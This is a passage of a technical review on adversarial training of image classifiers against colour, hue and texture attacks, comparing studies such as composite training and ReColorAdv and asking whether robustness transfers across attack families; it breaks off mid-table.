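# Adversarial training against colour and texture attacks, and whether the robustness carries over to other attacks

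## What colour and texture attacks are, and how a classifier is trained against them

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers compare classifiers on shared collections of labelled photographs. The two most important here are CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small pictures (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, and ImageNet, which has larger pictures in 1,000 classes. A good classifier labels about 95% of new CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but it is also easy to mislead. Anyone with access to the network's internals can create an adversarial example, such as a picture of a cat altered so that the network returns "truck" although people still see a cat.

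Most research on adversarial attacks studies changes too faint to notice. Colour and texture attacks make visible, sometimes drastic changes that still leave the object recognisable to people. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) named the idea and set two conditions for it. People must see the same object in the altered image as in the original, and the classifier's answer must change. A semantic attack searches for a change of colour, texture, style or attribute that meets both conditions.

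The usual defence is adversarial training, in which an attack alters each training image to try to mislead the model, and the model then learns from the altered image with its correct label. Most of the direct experiments with colour and texture date from 2018 to 2023, but *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, September 2026) applied the method to face recognition more recently.

### Attack families and their limits

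An attack family consists of all attacks that alter an image in the same kind of way. Each family would change a photograph of a red car on a grey road differently. A pixel attack adds or subtracts a little from each colour value separately, and the result looks like the same photograph, perhaps with a faint grain. A recolouring attack turns the car green or the road blue. A texture attack lays the surface pattern of another photograph, such as fish scales, over the bodywork. An edit by a generative model redraws the scene with some detail altered, such as the shape of the headlamps. In a photograph of a face, it might add a few years or turn the head. A spatial attack tilts the picture or slides parts of it by a pixel or two.

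Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, used a colouring network to recolour a photograph of a car, without requiring the colours to look natural. The road changed from grey to blue, and the classifier labelled the image "tench", a fish. They guessed that the classifier associated the blue with water. They also transferred texture onto a picture of a beacon until the classifier labelled it "nautilus".

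A pixel attack with no limit could replace one picture with another. The limit on how far an attack may go is called its budget. For pixel attacks, the budget usually limits an Lp norm, which measures the overall size of the changes, and pixel attacks limited this way are called Lp attacks. L0 counts how many values change, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10 the usual L-infinity budget is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, so an attack may change every value in the picture by up to 8.

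Semantic attacks often have budgets too, but a budget in degrees of hue does not guarantee that people still see the same class. Hosseini and Poovendran relied on "shape bias", people's tendency to name objects by shape more than by colour, to argue that they do. This is plausible for cars but much less so for lemons and limes, where changing the hue can change the correct class. In a user study by Bhattad and colleagues, online workers saw an altered image and its original for three seconds and picked the more realistic one. They picked the recoloured image 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3%, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference. But an image can look realistic and still show a different class. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such attacks on people, deals with this by making the class that human annotators assign part of the definition of an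 attack.

### Colour spaces, and why a hue shift has one parameter

Image files normally store each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue (RGB), so a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. An L-infinity attack can change each number independently, so it has 3,072 parameters to search over. For a 224 × 224 picture, a common input size for ImageNet, the count is 150,528.

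A hue shift is set by one number for the whole image. It uses HSV, which describes a colour by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (colourfulness, where zero gives grey) and value (brightness, defined as the largest of the three RGB numbers). The attack converts the picture to HSV, adds the same amount to the hue of every pixel and converts it back. Hosseini and Poovendran also shifted saturation, so their attack has two numbers for the whole image.

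Shifting the hue of a red pixel with RGB values (200, 40, 40) a third of the way round the colour wheel turns it into (40, 200, 40), a green of the same saturation and value. Two of its three channels change by 160, which is twenty times the L-infinity budget of 8. An attacker therefore has only one number to search over, the size of the hue shift, but can change pixels by far more than that budget. A model that withstands every change of up to 8 is not guaranteed to withstand such a shift.

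An attack is generally stronger when it has more parameters to adjust. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, prepared the same photographs at several resolutions and measured how large a pixel change an attack needed. For one classifier of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell about tenfold as the resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. The paper leaves open whether geometry or network design is responsible. Attack families can also differ widely in strength at a single resolution. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% accuracy. Their hue attack reduced its accuracy to 81.8%, and their L-infinity attack reduced it to zero.

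Distances in RGB match perceived differences poorly. The CIELUV colour space, which uses one number for lightness and two for the colour itself, is designed so that equal distances look roughly equally different. A budget in CIELUV therefore allows about the same visible change whatever the original colour. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, used it for ReColorAdv, an attack that passes every colour in the image through a single function. They also tried HSV but found it awkward, because the conversion from RGB has a discontinuous derivative and the standard search relies on derivatives.

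### The training objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. S is the set of changes δ that the budget allows, and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the training, a search for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. For a colour attack, one replaces x + δ with A(x; δ), the image after a transformation A of strength δ, where δ might be a hue angle. Hsiung and colleagues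 do this in composite training, which trains on chained colour, rotation and pixel attacks.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. For Lp budgets the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer, as *RobustBlack* (2024) points out. Training relies on an approximate search instead, usually projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

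The gradient ∇ gives, for every colour value, the direction that raises the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so each value moves by the same step α. The projection Π then brings back anything that has left the budget. (The attack climbs the loss, and the "descent" in the name refers to the loss with its sign reversed.)

Mądry and colleagues' recipe for CIFAR-10 takes seven steps of size 2 under a budget of 8. A colour value that is 100 in the original image can therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. The search starts at a random point inside the budget, say 103. If raising the value raises the loss, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection clips to 108. The other 3,071 values move at the same time, each in whichever direction raises the loss. After the seventh step, the altered image goes into ordinary training with its original label: the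 computer works out how the loss depends on each weight and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The next training step needs a new search because the network has changed.

A colour attack uses the same loop but changes fewer numbers. Hsiung and colleagues let saturation vary by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, with training steps of about 0.107. A search that increases the factor from 1.12 reaches 1.23, then 1.33, and clipping returns it to 1.3. Their hue budget covers the whole colour wheel, so clipping rules out no hue. With so few parameters, an attack can also work without gradients. Hosseini and Poovendran tried up to 1,000 random shifts per image. An attack that edits images with a generator such as StyleGAN searches over the list of numbers that the generator turns into a picture.

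The search might miss the worst change, and training on an approximate worst case might not lower the true objective. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. To justify the training, they used Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at the true worst-case change gives a valid direction for lowering the true objective. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for their networks, but the loss on adversarial images still fell steadily. This evidence comes from L-infinity attacks on small images and may not extend to a search over colours or textures.

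### Scoring a model under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. With the same network and attack budget, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

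Attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write down how the three figures fit together when the attacker leaves already misclassified images alone:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Two models can have the same robust accuracy even if one is much more sensitive to a hue attack. For example, a hypothetical model with 90% clean accuracy that loses 20% of its correct answers to the attack ends at 72% (0.90 × 0.80), and so does one with 75% clean accuracy that loses 4% (0.75 × 0.96). The attack succeeds five times as often against the first model. Success rate alone can also mislead. If a model answers "cat" to every picture, attacks on it have a success rate of zero because they can't change its answer, but it is right on only one in ten CIFAR-10 images.

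Such near-ties do occur. Under Hsiung and colleagues' hue attack on ImageNet, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 50.9%, and a composite-trained network's fell from 60.0% to 51.0%. The attack's success rates were 34.3% and 17.7%, respectively. The formula would give slightly lower robust accuracies, probably because the network got some images right after the attack that it had got wrong before. Papers also define success rate differently. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all test images, so its success rate is 100% minus robust accuracy.

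Researchers use a cross-attack table to see whether training against one attack helps against another. It has one row per training attack and one column per test attack. The numbers in this table are invented. Each cell gives robust accuracy in per cent, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| Training | No attack | Hue attack | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 72 (20) | 0 (100) |
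| On hue shifts | 75 | 72 (4) | 3 (96) |
| On pixel noise | 80 | 60 (25) | 48 (40) |

In the table's hue column, the model trained on pixel noise does worse than the ordinary model by either measure. In the pixel column, the model trained on hue shifts does only three points better than the ordinary one. The "no attack" column shows how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy.

Reading along a row is riskier because the columns' budgets are in different units, and a hue attack may look milder than a pixel attack only because its budget is tighter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns against comparing defences built for different kinds of budget. It also recommends checking, for each image, whether any of the attacks succeeds. A model that scores 60% against each of two attacks could score anywhere from 20% to 60% against an attacker who can choose either one for each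 image, depending on how much the failures overlap.

### Transfer, clean accuracy and the attacked cue

The value of this kind of training depends on whether robustness transfers, meaning that training on one attack family improves robustness against another. *TaFD* (2026) gives reason to doubt this, arguing that Lp and semantic attacks set conflicting training goals because a model must resist fine local changes to withstand Lp attacks but be insensitive to large changes to withstand semantic ones. The value also depends on how much the training reduces clean accuracy, and whether the gain under attack justifies that loss.

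A model can become immune to an attack by discarding the attacked cue, which is the image property that the attack manipulates, such as hue or surface texture. Discarding hue would do little harm when the model classifies trucks, but a good deal when it has to tell lemons from limes. The model can also learn something the training wasn't meant to teach. Shapira and colleagues found evidence that DiffPrivate, a leading semantic attack on face recognition, adds imperceptible pixel noise alongside its visible edits. A model trained on its images might learn to resist the noise and remain as vulnerable as before to a change of age or expression.

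## Training on shifts of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast

Shifts applied to a whole image are the easiest semantic attacks to build into training, because one or two numbers describe each of them. Two studies supply most of the direct evidence. In 2018 Hosseini and Poovendran trained a network on random shifts of hue and saturation. In 2023 Hsiung and colleagues published composite training, which searches for damaging shifts of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and chains them with rotation and pixel noise. In both studies, training on such shifts helped a good deal against the same shifts. A colour attack reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 5.7% in the 2018 study, but only to 81.8% in the later one.

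### A random search over two numbers

The 2018 attack draws one hue shift, δ_H, and one saturation shift, δ_S, for the whole image. With hue, saturation and value each on a scale from 0 to 1, the altered image is

$$x_H^* = (x_H+\delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x_S^* = \mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1), \qquad x_V^* = x_V$$

Hue wraps around because the colour wheel is a circle, while saturation is limited to the range 0 to 1. The shifts leave value unchanged, which keeps the object's structure visible. Shifting each pixel separately at random would also leave value unchanged, but the picture would look noisy.

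Hosseini and Poovendran tried up to 1,000 random shifts of hue and saturation on each image, stopping at the first that changed the network's answer. They drew each hue shift from the whole colour wheel, but widened the saturation range steadily from zero to ±0.5 halfway through and almost ±1 at the end. Images that fool the network early therefore keep roughly their original colourfulness, and only those that need many tries may turn grey or garish.

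The attack reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random hue shift, with saturation unchanged, was enough to cause misclassification for more than 14% of images. When the attack aimed for a particular wrong label, it succeeded in 35.4% of attempts. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine possible wrong labels, so the attack could produce about three of them for the average image.

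L-infinity training gave almost no protection. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell in accuracy from 87.3% to 8.4%, according to the results table (the introduction gives 8.6%).

As a defence, Hosseini and Poovendran trained VGG16 on original images and colour-shifted ones, drawing hue from the whole wheel and saturation shifts from −1 to 1, without searching for damaging shifts. The network scored 89.9% on unmodified images and 69.1% under the 1,000-try attack, so the attack's success rate fell from about 94% to 23%. This is a large gain for a 3.7-point loss in clean accuracy, but the attack used the same transformation as the training. Hosseini and Poovendran expected the network to remain vulnerable to other semantic attacks but did not test any.

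### How composite training builds its attack

Composite training replaces the random draws with a search and increases the number of types of change to six. In the formulas below, brightness and contrast act on RGB values between 0 and 1.

| Component | Formula | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | clip(x_H + δ, 0, 2π) | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | clip(x_S · δ, 0, 1) | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | clip(x + δ, 0, 1) | −0.2 to 0.2 |
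| Contrast | clip(x · δ, 0, 1) | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | turn about the centre by δ | −10° to 10° |
| L-infinity | separate change to each value | 8/255 (4/255 on ImageNet) |

A brightness shift of 0.2 is 51 on the 0-to-255 scale, more than six times the CIFAR-10 pixel budget, but every value in the picture must move by the same amount. Contrast and brightness overlap, because multiplying all values by 1.3 raises the contrast and also lightens the picture. The hue formula clips at the end of the colour wheel, whereas the 2018 attack wraps round. If the formula is taken literally, a magenta pixel at 300° shifted by 120° would stop at red (360°) instead of continuing to yellow (60°). The formula may simplify what the code does.

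The attack applies the components one after another, so each works on the output of the one before. If π is the order and A_k the k-th component, the finished image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = A_{\pi(6)}\big(A_{\pi(5)}(\cdots A_{\pi(1)}(x))\big)$$

For each component in turn, a version of projected gradient descent looks for the most damaging strength:

$$\delta_k^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon_k}\!\left(\delta_k^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{\delta_k} L\big(F(A_k(x;\delta_k^{t})),\,y\big)\right)$$

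F is the network, and ε_k is the budget from the table. If hue comes first and saturation second, the search takes seven steps to find a hue angle, then starts again on the recoloured image with a random saturation factor. The step size is 2.5 times the width of the budget, divided by twice the number of steps. In training, this is about 64° for hue, 0.07 for brightness and 3.6° for rotation.

Hsiung and colleagues also tried adjusting all the strengths at once, with the components in a fixed order, but the attack was weaker. Against an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, attacks using all five semantic components succeeded 30.9% of the time with joint search and 53.6% with component-wise search. They suggest that joint search is harder because it has more variables. Trying every combination on a grid would take far more computation, since ten settings for each of five components make 100,000 chains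 per image. The component-wise search took 250 steps, with five starting points and ten steps per component, and was still more effective than the grids they tried.

### Learning the order

An attack's success can depend on the order in which it applies the six changes. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues attacked an L-infinity-trained network with a hue shift followed by pixel noise and succeeded 72.3% of the time. With the noise first, the success rate was 64.6%. They point out that a network's resistance to small pixel changes around the original image may not hold around a recoloured one. For a composite-trained network, the order made almost no difference (60.9% and 60.8%).

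Six components have 720 possible orders, too many to try on every image. Hsiung and colleagues therefore learn the order with a six-by-six table of weights, Z, in which each row is a position in the chain and each column a component. All rows and columns sum to one. At each position, the attack applies all six components to the current image and averages the six results by the weights in that row:

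$$x_{\text{surr}}^{i} = \sum_{j} z_{ij}\, A_j(x_{\text{surr}}^{i-1};\,\delta_j)$$

The blended image serves only to make the loss depend smoothly on the weights, so that a gradient can be used to decide which components should move earlier or later. After each update, 20 rounds of rescaling (Sinkhorn normalisation) bring the rows and columns back to sums of one, and the Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment method, gives each component its own position. At test time the attack may revise the order up to five times. Compared with random orders, learned orders raised the success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet.

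Shapira and colleagues use a simpler chain in StyleAT, which always edits the face first and then adds an L-infinity attack to the edited image. They found that adding the L-infinity attack did not reduce robustness against semantic attacks without hidden noise.

### Fine-tuning from a robust network

Hsiung and colleagues found composite training from scratch unstable with so many kinds of change at once, so they start with a network already trained against L-infinity attacks and fine-tune it on the full six-component chain. They apply the components in the same order to every image in a batch. Every component runs to the end even if an earlier one has already caused a misclassification, because otherwise the network would rarely train on the later components.

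The method uses either random or learned orders. Training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors took about 16 hours with random orders and about 28 with learned orders. Training on ImageNet took about three days on 64 of these processors, using only random orders to save time.

Hsiung and colleagues compared two losses for adversarial training. The loss of Mądry and colleagues measures the model's error on attacked images, while TRADES measures its error on clean images and adds a penalty when the attack changes its predictions. Under the five semantic attacks on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 reached 66.0% accuracy with the loss of Mądry and colleagues and 40.4% with TRADES. Hsiung and colleagues used the loss of Mądry and colleagues for all their main results.

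### Results on CIFAR-10

The next table gives ResNet-50's robust accuracy in per cent, with attack success rates in brackets. "Five together" applies changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation in a learned order. AutoAttack is an ensemble of four strong pixel attacks, run here with the usual L-infinity budget.

| Training | Clean | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Contrast | Rotation | Five together | AutoAttack |
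|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 81.8 (14.4) | 94.0 (1.4) | 92.1 (3.3) | 93.7 (1.6) | 88.1 (8.0) | 44.2 (53.6) | 0.0 (100) |
| L-infinity | 87.0 | 70.8 (19.3) | 84.8 (2.6) | 77.0 (11.7) | 79.9 (8.4) | 79.5 (9.3) | 21.3 (75.5) | 49.2 (43.4) |
| Composite, random order | 82.3 | 81.2 (1.6) | 80.8 (1.9) | 80.1 (2.8) | 79.7 (3.3) | 78.3 (5.7) | 66.0 (19.8) | 38.7 (53.0) |
| Composite, learned order | 82.1 | 80.6 (2.0) | 80.8 (1.6) | 80.4 (2.2) | 79.5 (3.3) | 78.0 (5.8) | 66.6 (18.8) | 41.9 (49.0) |

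Composite training raises accuracy against the five semantic attacks combined to 66.0%, compared with 44.2% for the undefended network and 21.3% for the L-infinity-trained one. The L-infinity-trained network does worse than the undefended network on every semantic attack tested, in both attack success rate and robust accuracy.

Composite training does much less well in the single-attack columns. Under hue alone, the composite-trained network scores 81.2% and the undefended one 81.8%. Under saturation, brightness, contrast or rotation alone, the undefended network scores about 10 to 14 points higher. Its clean accuracy is 13 points higher, and none of these attacks lowers its accuracy enough to erase that lead. Composite training does make the network far less sensitive to hue, cutting the attack's success rate from 14.4% to 1.6%. The undefended network was already hardly sensitive to saturation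 and contrast, and with random orders the success rates of those two attacks rise slightly.

The hue result also depends on the network. On the larger WideResNet-34, accuracy under the hue attack is 75.8% for the undefended model and 82.3% for the composite-trained one, so the defence also improves robust accuracy there.

Composite training also loses some of the pixel robustness it starts with. Accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 49.2% to 38.7% with random orders and to 41.9% with learned ones. Hsiung and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, which fits the argument in *TaFD* that their training goals conflict. Among ten leading L-infinity-trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking, the order under AutoAttack was only weakly related to the order under composite attacks (rank correlations below 0.4, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

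When the attacker can use all six components, all the networks have low accuracy. The undefended ResNet-50 scores 0%, the L-infinity-trained one 3.7%, and the two composite-trained ones 18.8% and 21.8%. The attack succeeds on about three quarters of the images that the composite-trained networks classified correctly before the attack.

### Results on ImageNet and SVHN

SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and the network has to identify a digit in each image. The ImageNet rows use ResNet-50, and the SVHN rows use WideResNet-34. The L-infinity row for SVHN uses the TRADES loss.

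| Data and training | Clean | Hue | Five together | AutoAttack | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1 | 50.9 (34.3) | 20.6 (72.9) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 62.4 | 38.1 (39.9) | 9.0 (85.6) | 28.9 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, composite, random order | 60.0 | 51.0 (17.7) | 38.9 (34.6) | 20.9 | 11.8 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 95.4 | 93.3 (2.4) | 68.7 (28.0) | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| SVHN, L-infinity | 90.3 | 87.3 (4.0) | 34.7 (61.6) | 44.2 | 10.6 |
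| SVHN, composite, random order | 93.4 | 92.5 (1.1) | 82.8 (11.4) | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| SVHN, composite, learned order | 93.6 | 92.8 (1.0) | 83.7 (10.6) | 38.2 | 28.2 |

The pattern is much the same as on CIFAR-10, including the near-tie under hue shifts alone on ImageNet, where the composite-trained network's accuracy is uncertain by 2.5 points. A hue shift does little harm on SVHN even without a defence, because house numbers come in all colours and a digit's colour is unrelated to which digit it is.

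Hsiung and colleagues also added the attack components one at a time on ImageNet. With hue and saturation together, the composite-trained network leads the undefended one by only 2.4 points (48.2% against 45.8%). Adding rotation widens the lead to 11.1 points, then brightness to 16.4 and contrast to 17.8. Much of the advantage thus comes from long chains of attacks that include rotation, a spatial attack, so the benefit against colour attacks alone is likely to be smaller than the headline figures.

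The SVHN results also show that the choice of pixel attack can change which network looks more robust. Under a 20-step L-infinity attack, the composite-trained network with learned orders scores 54.1% and the L-infinity-trained one 53.3%. Under AutoAttack, the composite-trained network scores lower, with 38.2% against 44.2%.

Hsiung and colleagues trained their network on a chain of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and L-infinity noise, and every test used one or more of these six, so the results are not evidence of transfer to unseen attack families. When they conclude that the network is robust to any combination, they mean combinations of these six within the training budgets. To test transfer, they could have left one component, such as hue, out of training and then attacked with it, but they did not report such a test. They also did not try recolouring functions, textures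 or generated edits.

### Random shifts against optimised ones

Searching for damaging shifts takes far more computation than drawing them at random. Hsiung and colleagues ran a control on CIFAR-10 to see how much the search adds. They applied the semantic changes to a copy of the training set in advance, with random strengths and in random orders, and then ran regular adversarial training on that copy. The table gives accuracy for WideResNet-34, with learned attack orders in both attack columns.

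| Training | Clean | Five together | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only (TRADES) | 84.9 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| Random shifts, from scratch | 84.9 | 12.6 | 1.6 |
| Random shifts, from an ordinary network | 88.1 | 28.5 | 3.9 |
| Random shifts, from the L-infinity network | 85.4 | 47.5 | 9.8 |
| Composite, random order | 83.4 | 67.8 | 20.1 |
| Composite, learned order | 83.2 | 66.7 | 21.9 |

Adding random shifts to the L-infinity network raises accuracy under the five semantic attacks from 8.1% to 47.5%, and composite training raises it to 67.8%. On these figures, about two thirds of the gain needs no search over colours. Learning the order of the attacks during training doesn't improve accuracy against semantic attacks (66.7% with it, 67.8% without), but adds about two points against all six attacks.

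The control does not establish Hsiung and colleagues' conclusion that the search and the ordering are essential, because it differs from composite training in more than the search. Its shifts come from a fixed set made in advance, whereas composite training makes new ones at every step. It also probably uses a different loss, since its description cites the TRADES paper. If so, the right comparison is with composite training under TRADES, which scored 34.0% on WideResNet-34, compared with the control's 47.5%. The advantage of composite training may come as much from the loss as from the search.

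The random training of 2018 also suggests that training does not need a search. VGG16 reached 69.1% without one, against an attack that had 1,000 tries per image. However, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, reports a benefit from searching. It used a learned model of hue changes on SVHN and tested on images with an inverted colour spectrum. MRT, a method that looks for changes that are hard for the classifier, did slightly better than the baselines, while two related methods, MAT and MDA, did worse. The thesis's explanation is that SVHN already contains many hues, so further variety does not help and only hard cases are useful. The margin was small and hue hardly matters in SVHN, so the result is weak evidence about photographs of animals or vehicles.

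### Why the same kind of network scores 5.7% in one study and 81.8% in the other

Both attacks can shift hue anywhere on the colour wheel. The attack behind the 81.8% changes only hue, while the one behind the 5.7% also changes saturation and can change it by a very large amount. Hosseini and Poovendran add a number to the saturation, whereas Hsiung and colleagues, in their separate saturation attack, multiply it by at most 1.3. For a nearly grey pixel with a saturation of 0.1, adding 0.5 gives 0.6, a strong colour, but multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.13, which still looks grey. An overcast sky or a grey road can therefore turn vivid green only under Hosseini and Poovendran's 2018 attack.

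The searches also differ greatly in effort. The 2018 attack tries up to 1,000 shifts per image and needs only one to succeed, while the later attack takes ten gradient steps for each component. Its hue steps are about 64° long, if "the same as the training settings" means the training value, and steps that long can skip a narrow range of harmful hues. The later search seems to find little on CIFAR-10, since its 14.4% success rate on ResNet-50 is about what Hosseini and Poovendran got on VGG16 from one random hue shift.

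If each random shift had an independent 14% chance of fooling the network, trying twenty shifts per image would fool it on about 95% of images. Real tries are not independent, since some images are probably classified correctly at every hue, but a thousand tries should still fool the network on many more images than one try.

Architecture probably matters less. Under the hue attack, ResNet-50 scores 81.8% and WideResNet-34 scores 75.8%, a difference of six points, while the two studies differ by 76 points. VGG16 is an older design and may be more fragile than either.

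No experiment separates these explanations. Running the 1,000-try search on the ResNet-50, first with hue only and then with saturation as well, could do so with little compute. The same test would be useful for the defended network, because its 81.2% accuracy under hue shifts was measured with a search that may be weak. That network also trained only on saturation factors from 0.7 to 1.3, and the 2018 attack would go well outside that range.

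### Work from 2025 and 2026

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, measured how 36 vision models cope with one random colour shift per image on ImageNet. Their budgets were the whole wheel for hue, factors of 0.1 to 1.9 for saturation and contrast, and a wide range for brightness. None of the 36 had adversarial training. These are some of the attack success rates, in per cent:

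| Model | Hue | Saturation | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| ViT-MAE | 33.6 | 8.3 | 13.7 | 30.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 7.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 8.7 |
| DINOv2-G | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

The ResNet-50 figure for hue is close to the 14% success rate of a single random shift on CIFAR-10 in 2018. Hsiung and colleagues' hue search had a success rate of 34.3% on another ImageNet ResNet-50, so on ImageNet the search seems to find shifts that a single random draw misses. DINOv2-S and DINOv2-G are the smallest and largest models in a family trained without labels on 142 million curated images. DINOv2-G loses only 2.1% of its correct answers to a random hue shift. Size and better training data may give much of the resistance that composite training was meant to provide, but a random shift is a mild test, and Zimmerli and colleagues did not search for harmful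 shifts.

Their study does include adversarial fine-tuning, but with coloured patterns rather than colour shifts. They laid semi-transparent patterns of coloured polygons over half of the training images and fine-tuned three ResNet-50s for three epochs (passes through the training data). The training also protected the networks well against patterns of other shapes. Attacks using polygons of 5 and 20 sides succeeded less than 16% of the time, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% against the original network. Patterns in colours not used in training did more damage to all three networks, though training on two colour schemes instead of one reduced the damage. Robustness learned with some colours therefore need not extend to others. These results don't show how composite training would fare on the newer models.

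Standard networks still have the sensitivity to hue that Hosseini and Poovendran described in 2018. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, rotated the hue of ImageNet pictures and found that an ordinary ResNet-34 lost accuracy sharply at certain angles. They reduced the problem without adversarial training by training another ResNet-34 partly to match the predictions of a network that had learned from event-camera recordings. An event camera registers only changes in brightness. The new ResNet-34's accuracy stayed steady at all angles, but on unmodified images it was 4.2 points lower than the ordinary network's (69.7% versus 73.9%). They tested fixed rotations and did not search for the worst one for each image.

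The clearest recent test of random HSV training is *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026), which studied models that move a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. The attack is a spotlight, and an optimiser chooses its colour, strength, height and beam angle to make the robot fail. In one set of simulated tasks, it reduced an undefended model's success rate from 81.2% to zero. After training on random shifts over the whole hue circle, wide ranges of saturation and brightness, and milder changes of contrast and sharpness, the model completed 79.4% of the tasks in normal light and 78.8% under the optimised spotlight.

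In this experiment, training on random shifts was therefore enough to protect against an optimised attack. The robustness also extended slightly beyond the training shifts. Those changed the whole picture evenly, while the attacking spotlight coloured part of the scene and cast shadows. The two changes are still similar in kind, and the result is for robot control, not classification.

Random hue shifts hurt performance when Watanabe and colleagues gave a real robot a task that depended on colour, such as choosing between a red and a blue ball of the same shape. The model trained with these shifts succeeded in at most 48.8% of trials, compared with 78.8% for the undefended model, apparently because it had learned to ignore colour. Training with random changes of saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, but not hue, raised success to 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under attack.

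## Training on recoloured images: ReColorAdv and colour curves

A hue shift turns every colour in a picture by the same angle, whereas a recolouring function can treat each colour differently, for example by darkening the reds, leaving the greens alone and pushing the greys towards blue. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against such functions using ReColorAdv. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) did the same in *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space*, using the colour curves of photo-editing software.

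In both studies, training on the attack cut its success rate from over 90% to below 50%. A network trained on L-infinity noise withstood ReColorAdv better than the network trained on ReColorAdv, but had little defence against colour curves.

### How ReColorAdv changes a picture

ReColorAdv passes every pixel through one function f:

$$(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \to (f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

Here x_i is the colour of pixel i, written as three numbers, and f turns one colour into another. Two pixels that start with the same colour must end with the same colour, which helps to preserve outlines and shading. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that people are therefore less likely to notice the change, so the attack can be allowed larger changes than pixel noise. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack is a special case, in which f adds one number to every hue and another to every saturation.

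The attack can't search over all possible functions, so it lays a grid over the colour space and searches for a new colour at each grid point. In CIELUV, the grid has 16 levels of lightness and 32 levels on each of the two colour axes, or 16,384 points. Each new colour has three coordinates, so the attack has 49,152 numbers to choose, sixteen times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture contains. Most of these numbers have no direct effect on a given picture, because none of its pixels has a colour near those points. The lightness axis is coarser because, with more levels, the attack could turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

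Most colours fall between grid points. Trilinear interpolation calculates their changes by averaging the changes at the eight corners of the surrounding cell, with more weight for the nearer corners. The RGB version of the attack has 25 levels per axis, about 10.6 apart on the 0-to-255 scale, so a pixel with a red value of 120 lies about 30% of the way from one level to the next. Suppose its green value lies halfway across the cell and its blue value a fifth of the way. The table gives invented changes in red at the eight corners, and the weighted average 30% of the way along the red axis.

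| Corners | Low red | High red | 30% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low green, low blue | +20 | +10 | +17 |
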